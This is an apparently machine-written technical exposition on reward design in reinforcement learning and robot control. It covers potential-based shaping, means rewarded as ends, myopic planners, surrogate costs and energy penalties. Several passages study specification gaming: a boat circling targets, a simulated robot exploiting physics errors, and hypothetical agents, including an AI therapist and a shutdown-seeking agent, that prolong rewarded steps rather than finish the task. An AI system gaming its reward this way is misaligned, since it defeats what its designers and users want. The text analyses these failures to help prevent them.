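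Finally, the potential has to depend on the state, so the state has to contain whatever the designer wants to count. In a boat-racing game, an agent rewarded for hitting targets along the course learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly. A potential based on the number of different targets hit would have removed the incentive to circle, but only if the state recorded which ones the boat had already hit. In one of their experiments, Ng, Harada and Russell required an agent to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and they enlarged the state to include the flags collected so far.

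### Faults that potential-based shaping preserves

Potential-based shaping shifts every return equally, so it can't break a tie. On the three-by-three grid with the flower bed, a designer might try to protect the flowers by giving the centre square a potential of −3. Stepping onto the bed would then reduce the reward by 3, and stepping off would add the 3 back. With no discounting, the agent would still earn −4 whether it trampled the flowers or went round them. Shaping can't correct a misspecified reward either, because the unwanted behaviour keeps its full advantage in return and so remains optimal.

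In robotics, designers often want an added reward to change the optimal behaviour. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a 2023 study of a running humanoid robot, compares two ways of rewarding the same quantity. A direct term rewards its value at every step, while a potential-based term rewards only its improvement. Most successes in robotics have relied on direct terms, which don't guarantee that the optimal behaviour stays the same. If the quantity measures something the designer wants for its own sake, such as an upright torso, a direct term is the right choice because the optimal gait should depend on it.

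Exploration bonuses are a better candidate for the potential-based form. They reward an agent for behavior such as reaching unfamiliar states, which the designer wants only during learning. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to convert such bonuses so that they do not change the optimal policies. In tests on two small grid environments, the conversion kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could also speed up training.

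### Means rewarded as ends

Someone may eat vegetables for the taste or only to be healthy. In the second case, eating vegetables is a means, or instrumental goal, and health is the end, or terminal goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study reward functions that give a means some of the reward that belongs to its end. They construct an environment in which a small error of this kind produces the worst possible behaviour, even though it might seem harmless, or even helpful, to encourage the agent to work the way a person would.

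It has three states, and in each the agent can choose to move or to stay.

| State | Reward per step | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability $\epsilon$, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Reaches the terminal goal | Remains |
| Terminal goal | $M$ | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

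Marklund and colleagues judge a policy by its average reward per step over unlimited time. With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the instrumental goal and one at the terminal goal. A round takes 102 steps on average and earns −1 + 20 = 19, or about 0.186 per step. This matches their general formula for the best possible average, $\epsilon(M-1)/(1+2\epsilon)$. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average of −1.

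Suppose the designer replaces the −1 at the instrumental goal with $M/20 = 1$ to encourage the agent along the way. The agent receives this altered reward, called the proxy, while the true reward still measures what the designer wants.

| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 21/102 ≈ 0.206 | 19/102 ≈ 0.186 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay at the instrumental goal | 1 | −1 |

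The agent gets almost five times as much proxy reward by staying at the instrumental goal as by completing the round. The terminal goal is worth 20 times as much per visit, but the agent can visit it only once every 102 steps.

In this environment, a proxy reward of $M/20$ at the instrumental goal is more than enough to change the best policy. The change happens when that reward passes about 0.198, so raising it from 0.19 to 0.2 would turn a harmless reward into a disastrous one. The threshold also depends heavily on the dynamics. If the agent left the common state with probability 0.1, a round would take only 12 steps and earn 1.75 per step in proxy reward, and a reward of 1 at the instrumental goal would be harmless.

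Their Theorem 1 generalises the example. It uses the value $V_*(s)$ of a state, which measures how much reward an optimal agent can expect after starting there, relative to its long-run average. In the worked case, the instrumental goal has a lower reward than the common state but a value about 18.6 higher, because the 20 comes next. A proxy conflates reward and value if, apart from a change of scale and a constant, it equals

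$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some $\beta$ above 0 and at most 1. The theorem holds for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small. If $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average reward of −1.

With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a $\beta$ of about 0.061 is already too large. The proof requires much more extreme values, with $M$ above $9/\beta^2$, or more than 2,400 for the same $\beta$. The failure can therefore occur well outside the range in which the theorem guarantees it.

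Marklund and colleagues trace the danger to two properties of the environment:

- Some states offer high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states offer high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

They have proved the result only for the three-state example and expect it to hold more widely. They also doubt that real proxies will fit their exact definition of conflation. Still, tasks with both properties are easy to think of. They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, who might start by resisting a compulsion for a minute and gradually work up to longer periods. If the system earns reward for each short abstention, it can earn more by repeating that exercise forever than by curing the patient, because a cured patient would stop coming. They describe a similar problem with an agent whose goal is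 to shut down. If it earns reward for steps towards shutting down, it may stay on to keep taking them. Rewards learned from human choices can contain the same error, since people often choose an option for what it will lead to.

In the three-state example, a designer can give the same hint without changing which policy is best. Suppose the instrumental goal has a potential of 2 and the other states have a potential of 0. The agent gains 2 when it arrives at the instrumental goal, gains nothing while it stays and loses 2 when it leaves. Over a long run these amounts average out to zero for every policy, so the average reward per step remains −1 for staying and 0.186 for moving on.

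### Deciding whether a progress term is safe

Before adding a reward term, the designer can ask whether the thing it rewards would still be worth having if it never led to the goal. Undamaged flowers would still be worth having, so a penalty for trampling them belongs in the task as an ordinary reward, and the designer has to choose its weight. Being halfway to the goal is worth nothing in itself, so a term for it should take the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\gamma$ is the learner's discount factor and the potential $\Phi$ is zero wherever an episode ends. The size of the term then has no effect on which policies are optimal.

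Sometimes a progress term can't take that form, perhaps because the state doesn't record what the designer wants to count. The designer has to find the highest-return way for the agent to collect the term without finishing the task, including by standing still. In an undiscounted task that ends at a goal, any loop with a positive total reward is a fault. On Klassen's row of positions, a bonus of $b$ for each step right makes a lap worth $b - 2$. The direct ride is best if $b < 2$. If $b = 2$, the agent earns the same return however many laps it rides before going to the goal, so its behaviour is underdetermined. If $b > 2$, the reward is misspecified. For a task that goes on indefinitely, the designer compares average rewards per step, like the 1 and the 0.206 in the three-state example.

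A bonus that the agent can collect only once per episode is less dangerous. Such bonuses can raise a policy's return by at most their total, so reaching the goal remains the best choice if it is worth more than every alternative by a margin larger than that total. The agent may still make detours to collect bonuses.

### The cost of a good potential

Any potential function that meets the conditions is safe, but most don't help. The best choice would be the optimal value function, which gives the return an optimal agent would earn from each state. On the row of positions, these values are 97, 98, 99 and 100, with 0 at the goal. Used as potentials, they make every correct step earn 0 and every step back earn −2. An agent that looked only at its next reward would go straight to the goal, which is why potentials also appeal to designers of short-horizon planners. Using a value function directly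 as the reward, however, can be disastrous. In the three-state example, this is the extreme case of conflation, with $\beta = 1$.

*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that the optimal values would be the ideal potential, but a designer who knew them would already have solved the task. It proposes using the learner's current estimate of those values instead and updating the potential during training.

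Ng, Harada and Russell based their potentials on rough estimates. Their simplest test was a square grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1, and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise in a random one. Random moves roughly cancel out, so the agent advances about 0.8 squares per step on average. As Klassen explains, they therefore set the potential to minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. On a ten-by-ten grid, that gives −22.5 at the start. They also tried half this potential, to represent a less accurate guess. For the task with four flags, they estimated the time needed to reach the goal directly and multiplied it by the fraction of the task that remained.

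Such an estimate requires some knowledge of the task, and a bad one can slow learning. Wiewiora explains why in terms of Q-values, the learner's estimates of the return that will follow each action in each state. He compares a learner that receives potential-based shaping with one that doesn't but starts with $\Phi(s)$ added to all its Q-values for state $s$. Given the same experiences, the two make identical updates. They also choose actions with identical probabilities if those choices depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state, as they do in the most common methods. For a learner that keeps its Q-values in a table, potential-based shaping therefore has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values. If these are too low, the learner may settle for the first actions that turn out better than expected and take very long to find the goal.

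Even adding a constant to the potential can change how much the agent explores. At $\gamma = 0.99$, raising the potential of every nonterminal state by 100 subtracts 1 from the reward for each step that doesn't end the episode. Actions the agent has tried then tend to look worse than untried ones, so it explores more. Lowering those potentials by 100 has the opposite effect. The optimal policy is the same in both cases, but Müller and Kudenko (2025) find that the benefit of shaping depends on the initial Q-values and the task's own rewards, and they derive a shift of the potential that increases this benefit. A designer who tries a sensible potential and sees no improvement may therefore only need to add a constant.

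## Fitting the reward to a planner with a short horizon

A reward can rank behaviours correctly over a whole episode and still lead a robot to choose the wrong one if its planner adds up only the next few rewards. In an invented example, a hopper's reward at each step is its forward speed plus a survival bonus $b$. It can hop steadily at a speed of 1 for the whole episode, or lunge at a speed of 3 for five steps and then fall, which ends all reward. The first step of a lunge commits the hopper to the fall, so replanning can't prevent it.

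With $b = 1$, steady hopping earns 2,000 over an episode of 1,000 steps and a lunge earns 20. The intended behaviour earns far more over the full task, so the reward isn't misspecified. However, model predictive control (MPC) compares plans over only $H$ steps. Over that horizon, steady hopping scores $H(1+b)$, while the lunge scores $H(3+b)$ if $H \le 5$ and $5(3+b)$ if $H > 5$.

| Horizon $H$ | Lunge, $b = 1$ | Steady hopping, $b = 1$ | Bonus at which steady hopping wins |
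|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 6 | None |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | None |
| 6 | 20 | 12 | Above 9 |
| 8 | 20 | 16 | Above 7/3 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | Above 1 |
| 12 | 20 | 24 | Above 3/7 |

With $b = 1$, the lunge scores higher at every horizon below 10. At a horizon of 5, no bonus, however large, helps, because both plans collect it five times and the lunge stays 10 ahead. At 8, steady hopping collects three more bonuses than the lunge, and those three bonuses have to make up a deficit of 7 in speed. A planner is myopic when its horizon is too short to include consequences that matter for the task. As the table shows, a designer may be able to compensate by changing the reward, but only if the horizon reaches past the fall.

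These figures assume that the planner compares only two plans, lunging immediately and hopping to the end. A more thorough search would also consider plans that hop first and lunge later. At a horizon of 8, the best of these hops for three steps and then lunges for five, which scores 26. The robot executes only the first hop before planning again, and each new plan postpones the lunge by another step, so the robot never falls. At a horizon of 5 or less, lunging immediately is the best plan, and a better search only finds it more reliably.

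Adding a terminal value, an estimate of the reward still to come, at the end of a short plan makes the planner choose hopping over lunging at any horizon. A plan with a lunge in it never scores more than 10 above steady hopping, so adding more than 10 to plans that end with the hopper upright is enough. "Upright" has to mean that the hopper can keep hopping. Three steps into a lunge, its torso may still be high, and a terminal value based on height alone would add as much to the lunge as to a hop.

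### Speed rewards in a short-horizon controller

Nagabandi and colleagues ran into this problem when they gave their controller the standard rewards for forward speed. They suggest that too short a horizon may have hurt performance because the controller acted greedily and entered states from which it couldn't recover. One robot, the half-cheetah, also did worse with a long horizon. When they ran its learned model forward for 100 steps on a fixed series of commands, some predictions, including the position of the centre of mass, drifted away from the simulator's results.

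They settled on a different horizon for each robot. The last column of this table gives the number of motor commands the controller must choose in a single plan.

| Robot | Horizon in steps | Length of one step | Horizon in seconds | Sequences compared | Commands per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 20 | 0.15 s | 3.0 | 5,000 | 40 |
| Half-cheetah | 20 | 0.01 s | 0.2 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Hopper | 40 | 0.02 s | 0.8 | 1,000 | 120 |
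| Ant | 5 | 0.02 s | 0.1 | 15,000 | 40 |

A freely falling body drops about 5 centimetres in 0.1 seconds, so the ant's controller could hardly foresee a fall. With a horizon of 40 steps, the controller would have had to choose 320 commands at once, and Nagabandi and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling may not be enough for long plans with many motors. Planning over a long horizon can therefore fail because the search is inadequate, as well as because the model is inaccurate.

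The hopper learned a double or triple hop within about 10,000 steps and then stopped improving. Nagabandi and colleagues explain that a reward for forward velocity alone couldn't get the limited-horizon controller to keep the hopper upright for longer. The hopper's reward also includes a survival bonus of 1 per step, but the controller's published score is a plain sum over the 40 predicted steps, with no rule for ending the sum when the model predicts a fall. If the formula is taken literally, the bonus adds 40 to every candidate action sequence, including those in which the hopper falls, so it cannot affect the choice between them.

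The horizon of 0.8 seconds was probably long enough to include a fall, since a body dropped from a height of one metre lands in about 0.45 seconds. But it left out nearly all the reward the hopper would lose by falling. Within the plan, a fallen hopper loses a few tenths of a second of forward motion, and a fast dive may make up for that. The runs that Nagabandi and colleagues saved from this controller had an average total reward of 100. If the reward was the published one, which includes 1 for every step, a hopper that moved forward can't have stayed up for more than 100 steps on average, or 2 seconds.

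They then trained a policy to imitate the controller and improved it with TRPO, a model-free method. TRPO learned from whole episodes, which ended when the hopper fell, so a fall now meant losing all the later bonuses. They used a discount factor of 0.995. The sum of the discount weights, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is a common measure of a learner's effective horizon, and here it is 200 steps, or 4 seconds for the hopper. The hopper succeeded at the task, and this combination needed three to five times less data than TRPO alone. The same reward formula had produced two or three hops with one algorithm and a lasting gait with another, so the reward was not the only cause of the earlier failure.

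Nagabandi and colleagues expect that their controller would have scored higher with a reward of their own design, such as one for following a straight path, but they report no test of this. It is plausible for the swimmer and the ant, because a penalty for leaving the line gives the planner an immediate signal of drift. It is harder to see how a path reward would help the hopper, which moves in a vertical plane and can't leave the line. The reward would then measure only progress, which the hopper can make by diving. The penalties they suggest adding for falling or jumping too high seem more likely to help.

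### Shaping that acts as a terminal value

Potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policies of the full problem unchanged, can still change what a short-horizon planner does. Suppose the designer adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to every reward in an $H$-step plan that starts from the current state $s_t$. The intermediate potentials cancel as before, and the plan's score changes by

$$\gamma^H\,\Phi(\hat{s}_{t+H}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

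All the candidate plans start from the same state, so $-\Phi(s_t)$ is the same for each of them. The remaining term, $\gamma^H\Phi(\hat{s}_{t+H})$, depends only on where the plan ends, so over a finite plan the potential acts as a terminal value.

In the lunge example, let the potential be 12 while the hopper can keep hopping and 0 once it can no longer avoid falling. With $b = 1$ and no discounting, steady hopping at a horizon of 5 still scores 10, while the lunge's score drops from 20 to 8. A learner that maximised the full return with the same shaped reward would still do as well on the original reward. A larger survival bonus doesn't guarantee this, because it changes what that learner would do whenever speed and safety conflict. The guarantee is useful to anyone who, like Nagabandi and colleagues, plans first and then fine-tunes with a model-free method.

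The guarantee doesn't extend to the planner, whose choices depend on the size of the potential. A potential of 8 would be enough to prevent the lunge at a horizon of 3 but not at 5, where the lunge would score 12. Too large a potential makes a robot too cautious. Suppose a faster gait adds 1 to a plan's score and raises the chance of a fall by one percentage point. If staying upright has a potential of 50, the added risk lowers the score by 0.5, and the planner chooses the faster gait. At a potential of 200, the risk lowers the score by 2, and the planner keeps to the slower gait. The right choice depends on the expected future reward of an upright hopper, which a value function estimates.

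### Learning the terminal value

A designer who can't write down a good potential can have the robot learn one. The robot acts, the program records how much reward follows each kind of state, and a neural network learns to predict that amount. The planner then maximises

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r(\hat{s}_{t+k}, a_{t+k}) + \gamma^H\,\hat{V}(\hat{s}_{t+H}),$$

where $\hat{V}$ is the learned estimate. If $\hat{V}$ is wrong by at most $e$, the comparison of two plans is wrong by at most $2\gamma^H e$. Discounting does little to reduce this over a short plan. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and 40 steps, $\gamma^H$ is still about 0.67.

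The learned value estimate can reflect consequences far beyond any horizon the planner could search, and nobody has to identify them in advance. But it makes MPC somewhat less flexible, because a value function depends on the reward as well as the dynamics, so a new task generally requires new training. A handwritten potential for staying upright doesn't have this drawback, since a robot needs to stay upright on every path.

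### A separate reward for a limited planner

Potentials and value functions add to the original reward. A more radical remedy is to give the planner a different reward. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) treats the agent's reward as something for the designer to optimise. The designer's own reward serves as the task metric, while an internal reward guides the agent. The best internal reward is the one that makes this particular agent perform best on the designer's reward. The designer's reward would be sufficient for an agent with unlimited computing power and a perfect model, but an agent with limits, such as a short horizon, may do better with a different one.

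In the lunge example, suppose the internal reward is minus the difference between the hopper's speed and 1. Steady hopping then scores 0 per step and the lunge scores −2, so even a planner that looks one step ahead will hop. But this reward misdescribes the task. If the hopper later discovered a stable gait at a speed of 2, which the designer would welcome, the internal reward would score it below steady hopping. A planner that looked far enough ahead to avoid the lunge without the internal reward would do better with the original reward.

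Finding a good internal reward is also hard. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* notes that the first work on such rewards searched exhaustively through a set of candidates, which doesn't scale. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) instead adjusted the internal reward gradually, using the agent's experience as it acts.

### Cost functions designed for MPC

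Jain, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control*, applied this idea to simulated driving. They work with costs, which a planner minimises, instead of rewards. The true cost $C$ is a weighted sum of features such as collisions, leaving the road, driving on lane lines and missing a target speed. The planner receives a surrogate cost with the same kinds of features but different weights $\theta'$. They look for the weights that minimise

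$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} C\big(x_t, u_t(\theta')\big)\right],$$

where $x_t$ is the state and $u_t(\theta')$ is the first control in the plan that MPC makes with those weights. The planner looked 5 steps ahead, while the tasks lasted 15 or 20 steps. The sum therefore covers the whole drive and counts what the car did, not what it planned to do.

The search uses an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES, which proposes a group of weight vectors. MPC drives the car with each one, and the program adds up the true cost of each drive. CMA-ES then proposes new weights closer to the ones that did best. The search stops after 85 candidates and returns the best one.

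In one scenario, the car is behind a slower one. Changing lanes incurs an immediate penalty for crossing a lane line, while the benefit of keeping its speed builds up gradually. With the true cost, the planner's horizon was too short for the benefit to outweigh the penalty, so the car slowed down and stayed behind. The surrogate penalised driving in the centre of the car's lane, which made the car move into the next lane and reduced the true cost by 86 per cent.

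Jain and colleagues also tried a learned terminal cost in this scenario, using an existing method called POLO. Adding it to the true cost reduced the cost of the drive by 60 per cent. Using both the surrogate and the terminal cost reduced it by 80 per cent, and they conclude that the two remedies complement each other. Their figures support only half of this conclusion, since adding the surrogate improved on the terminal cost alone, but the surrogate alone had done slightly better than the two together. This comparison covers one scenario with one starting position, so it is weak evidence of which remedy is better in general.

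Two further scenarios concern planner limits other than the horizon:

- **Local search.** The car had to move into the right-hand lane, but another car was beside it. The planner improved a single initial plan by small changes and never found that it could slow down and let the other car pass. A surrogate with a lower penalty for collisions and a higher one for being far from the right-hand lane led it to do so, and cut the true cost by 24 per cent.
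- **Replanning.** A slow car ahead was straddling two lanes, and the planner didn't know which it would take. MPC plans as if it will never learn anything new, so it slowed down and picked a lane arbitrarily. A surrogate that cared less about lane lines and more about speed kept the car in the middle until the other driver chose, and cut the true cost by 49 per cent.

They repeated all three scenarios with a simulated crosswind that the planner's model left out. The search again found surrogates that lowered the true cost to about the same level as without wind, because it scored each candidate by how the car actually moved.

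A surrogate might work only from the starting states used to find it, so Jain and colleagues tested theirs from 24 new ones. In the lane-change and merging scenarios, weights found from a single starting state also worked from the new ones. In the scenario with the undecided driver, surrogates found from fewer than five starting states often did worse than the true cost, and only those found from more than five consistently did better.

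The merging scenario shows that a cost function can mislead someone trying to learn what a system is for. A reviewer who saw the lower collision penalty could reasonably conclude that the designers had become careless about crashes, although they had kept the true cost and used it to judge every drive. The search also has to run the planner with every candidate cost function, good or bad, which is practical in a simulator but much less so on a road.

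### Discounting as a short horizon

A model-free learner can be short-sighted too, because its discount factor makes distant rewards count for little. The obvious remedy is to raise the discount factor, but this often makes learning with neural networks unstable. Tessler and Mannor (2020), in *Reward Tweaking*, trained a simulated hopper with discount factors from 0.9 to 1 and measured its total undiscounted reward. Performance peaked at about 0.99. Below that the learner was myopic, and above it the noise in training outweighed the benefit of looking further ahead. (A short horizon can also be deliberate, as a safeguard.)

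In a two-step example, going left earns 0.5 and then 0.5, while going right earns 0 and then 2. Going right has the higher total. With discounting, though, its return is $2\gamma$ and the return for going left is $0.5 + 0.5\gamma$, so the learner goes right only if $\gamma$ is above 1/3. Every finite task of this kind has a critical value of $\gamma$ above which the policy that is best with discounting is also best without it.

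For a learner limited to discount factors below the critical value, Tessler and Mannor look for a surrogate reward whose discounted sum ranks trajectories in the same order as the original undiscounted sum. They prove that one exists for any discount factor above 0, provided the surrogate may depend on the time step. Dividing the original reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ gives such a surrogate, because it cancels the discounting exactly. But at $\gamma = 0.9$ this multiplies the reward at step 100 by about 38,000, and a learner that couldn't handle a high discount factor is unlikely to handle rewards scaled by that much.

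Their method learns a surrogate from experience instead. It takes pairs of trajectories, or parts of trajectories, that the agent has already produced, checks which had the higher total reward and trains the surrogate to give that one the higher discounted sum. The agent then trains on the surrogate, produces new trajectories and the cycle repeats. (The loss function as printed is the probability that the surrogate ranks a pair correctly, and the algorithm minimises it. An implementer should minimise its negative logarithm.)

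In one grid-world test, each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, except that a step in a puddle gives −0.5. The best route has a total reward of −6.5. With a discount factor below about 0.7, an agent trained on the original reward stays in the puddle and ends with −11. This threshold makes sense if the goal is two ordinary steps from the puddle. Staying forever then has a discounted return of $-0.5/(1-\gamma)$, and leaving has a return of $-(1+\gamma)$. Leaving is better only when $\gamma^2 > 0.5$, which means $\gamma$ must be above about 0.71.

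They report that on the hopper, the surrogate improved performance throughout the myopic range, even at a discount factor of 0.99, but didn't fix the instability at higher discount factors. They also argue that planning with a lower discount factor makes the agent more robust to errors in its model. Their bound on the effect of these errors shrinks as the discount factor falls, but it is also proportional to the largest surrogate reward, which may be much larger than the largest original one.

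### When a longer horizon makes things worse

A hopper can also choose the lunge because its learned model is wrong, even when its horizon is long. Suppose the model was trained on data with few falls and predicts that a lunge continues at a speed of 3. With a horizon of 40 and $b = 1$, the lunge then scores 160 and steady hopping scores 80. Each extra step of planning increases this false advantage. A terminal value doesn't help either, because the model predicts that the hopper will still be upright at the end.

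Two simple tests can help distinguish these failures, which can look identical from outside. A designer with a simulator can replace the learned model with it during planning. If the robot still lunges, the fault lies in the horizon, the search or the reward. The designer can also execute a whole plan without replanning and compare the actual reward with the predicted reward. A planner that exploits its model receives less than it predicted, but a myopic planner may predict its five steps perfectly.

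Not every error in a model is exploitable. An error that affects all plans equally leaves their order alone, much like the A1's low velocity estimates. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) builds its definition on order. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true dynamics $T$, and $J_{T'}(\pi)$ its expected return under the model $T'$. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies with

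$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi),$$

so that the model prefers the policy that is really worse.

If a policy can vary continuously, for instance in how often it takes each action, any model that doesn't rank all policies exactly as the true dynamics do will reverse the order of some pair. The only exception is the degenerate case in which all policies earn the same return. The proof considers small changes to a policy. If some small change raises the return under the model and lowers it under the true dynamics, the policies before and after the change form such a pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two rankings must be identical. The result also holds among nearly optimal policies and among nearly deterministic ones.

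Taken alone, this result says little about how much damage to expect, because a reversal between two policies that differ by a millionth counts as much as one that ends in a fall. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adds a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and asks when no pair of policies is reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ in both rankings. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the model's largest error in the probability of any set of next states. No such reversal can happen as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

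$$\frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With a tolerance of 1, the most that a single step can earn, this safe horizon is 11 steps for a model error of 1 per cent and 101 steps for an error of 0.01 per cent. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the effective horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$. Under this rule, planning ten times as far requires a model a hundred times as accurate.

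The example that shows the formula can't be improved is easy to adapt to a hopper that gets a reward of 1 for each step it stays up. The hopper has two gaits, one that never falls and one that falls with a probability of 1 per cent at each step. The model swaps these probabilities, so the planner chooses the risky gait. At an effective horizon of 11, the safe gait is actually worth 11 and the risky one 10, so the planner loses 1. At a horizon of 101, they are worth 101 and 50.5. The model's error is the same in both cases, but the loss is about 50 times larger at the longer horizon.

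The theorem covers tasks with a finite number of states and actions, and its formula shouldn't be used with a robot's figures. A neural network that predicts a single next position, as Nagabandi and colleagues' did, is almost never exactly right. By the measure $\delta$, a prediction that is off by a millimetre is as wrong as one that is off by a metre, so the error is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to $1+\varepsilon$. For robots, the useful part is the general relation that a larger model error calls for a shorter horizon. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues' 2015 finding that planners should look less far ahead when data is scarce.

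### Looking further with a better model

Researchers have recently tried to make long plans reliable by improving the model. In *WestWorld*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained one model on data from 89 simulated and real robot environments, then adapted it to particular robots. For control they used MPPI, a form of MPC that samples many action sequences and averages them, giving more weight to those with lower predicted cost. They planned 100 steps ahead for a hopper and a two-legged walker, and 40 steps ahead for the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. At the simulator's default step of 0.008 seconds, 100 steps is 0.8 seconds, so their hopper's planning horizon may have been no longer in seconds than that of the 2017 hopper.

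The WestWorld experiments kept the task and the planner's settings, including its horizon, fixed and changed only the model, so the results show how much the model matters. Broad pretraining raised WestWorld's total reward on the hopper from 555 to 2,254. It raised the total for TrajWorld, the strongest competing model, from 366 to 534, but lowered the total for TDM, another competitor, from 242 to 155. On a real Go1 robot, a compressed version of WestWorld walked straight to its target, while a version of TrajWorld prepared in the same way couldn't reliably stand up and walk.

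Wang and colleagues warn that small errors compound over such long plans and that the planner may try actions unlike anything in the training data. This is hard to prevent with data collected the way theirs was. They recorded the sequences that MPPI sampled at each step and mostly kept the best tenth, so the data contained far more good behaviour than bad. A model trained only on good behaviour would have little basis for predicting a fall. They also added every sampled sequence from three further episodes to make the data more varied.

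A designer can't always wait for a better model. If the hopper's model is reliable for only three steps, the planner can't reliably plan far enough ahead to include the fall at the end of the lunge, so no survival bonus can stop it from choosing the lunge. A terminal value still can, provided it is lower for a hopper three steps into a lunge than for one three steps into a hop.

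## Narrowing the means: energy, constraints and example motions

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, trained a simulated Unitree A1, the four-legged robot that Smith and colleagues taught to walk outdoors, to follow velocity commands. Let $v$ be the robot's horizontal velocity, $\omega$ its turning rate, and $v^*$ and $\omega^*$ the commanded values. The task reward at each step was

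$$w^v \exp(-\lVert v^* - v\rVert) + w^\omega \exp(-|\omega^* - \omega|).$$

With this reward alone, the robot learned to move by vibrating its legs against the ground. It followed its commands closely, but the motion relied on errors in the simulator's physics, and the team considered it too violent to try on a real robot.

They compared this robot with two others. One also had 13 hand-written style terms, which are reward terms for how the robot acts, and the other had a style reward learned from recordings of a dog. The table gives each robot's average speed and its cost of transport, which is the energy it uses divided by its weight times the distance it covers. At a cost of transport of 14, a robot uses enough energy for each metre it travels to lift itself 14 metres.

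| Commanded speed (m/s) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, task reward only | 0.42 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| Speed, hand-written style terms | 0.41 | 0.88 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| Speed, example motions | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.52 |
| Cost of transport, task reward only | 14.03 | 8.00 | 6.05 | 5.18 |
| Cost of transport, hand-written style terms | 1.54 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Cost of transport, example motions | 1.07 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.12 |

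The task reward has no term for vibration, and the three robots score about the same on it. Calculated from average speeds, which hide moment-to-moment errors, the velocity term at 1.2 m/s is 0.98 of its maximum for the vibrating robot and 0.92 for the one with hand-written terms. At 0.4 m/s, the robot with hand-written terms is slightly ahead. The task reward therefore leaves the behaviour underdetermined, or very nearly so, and the designer needs a way to choose among motions that follow the commands about equally well.

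### A cost on energy

The control costs in the standard speed rewards are a rough attempt at this. Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *LoComposition*, used mechanical power instead. They trained a Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot, with the reward

$$r = r_{\text{track}} - \lambda \sum_j |\tau_j \dot q_j|,$$

where $\tau_j$ is the torque, or turning force, at joint $j$ and $\dot q_j$ is the speed at which the joint turns. Their product is the joint's power in watts. The tracking reward is at most 1.5 per step, and the final weight $\lambda$ was 0.008.

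The formula has no term for feet or rhythm, but it can still select a gait, because some gaits need more power than others at the same speed. Without the energy cost, the Go2 learned to bound, pushing off with its front and back legs in turn, at an average cost of transport of 1.18. With it, the robot learned to trot, moving diagonal pairs of legs together, at 0.28. For a 15-kilogram robot, which is roughly the Go2's weight, those figures imply the following rewards at a commanded speed of 1 m/s, if both gaits follow the command perfectly.

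| Behaviour | Tracking reward | Power | Energy penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0.52 | 0 W | 0 | 0.52 |
| Bounding | 1.50 | 174 W | 1.39 | 0.11 |
| Trotting | 1.50 | 41 W | 0.33 | 1.17 |

Trotting earns more reward than bounding at any positive weight, and more than standing still as long as the weight is below about 0.024. But a robot that has discovered only the bound would earn more by standing still once the weight exceeds about 0.006. This may be why it helped Kordos and colleagues to raise the weight gradually from zero over 12,000 rounds of training, by which time the robot could already walk.

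The trotting gait, which used less energy, also worked better on the real Go2, although the bounding robot, trained without an energy penalty, had climbed harder terrain in simulation. On a course with a 10-centimetre step, a 20-centimetre step and a ramp down, the trotting robot succeeded in four trials out of five and the bounding robot in none. The bounding robot spent 22 to 26 per cent of its time with no foot on the ground, which left it little margin for errors in timing. When Kordos and colleagues delayed the motor commands by 20 milliseconds in simulation, the bounding robot's velocity error rose from 0.17 to 0.47 m/s, while the trotting robot's rose from 0.19 to 0.26 m/s.

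An energy penalty can also make a robot lift its feet too little. As Kordos and colleagues raised the penalty's weight, the robot reached lower levels of terrain difficulty. It needed a map of the ground ahead to lift its feet higher only where the terrain required it. With the map, it lifted them 2.28 centimetres on flat ground and 5.72 on rough ground. Without the map, it made little progress and held one front leg out to feel for obstacles.

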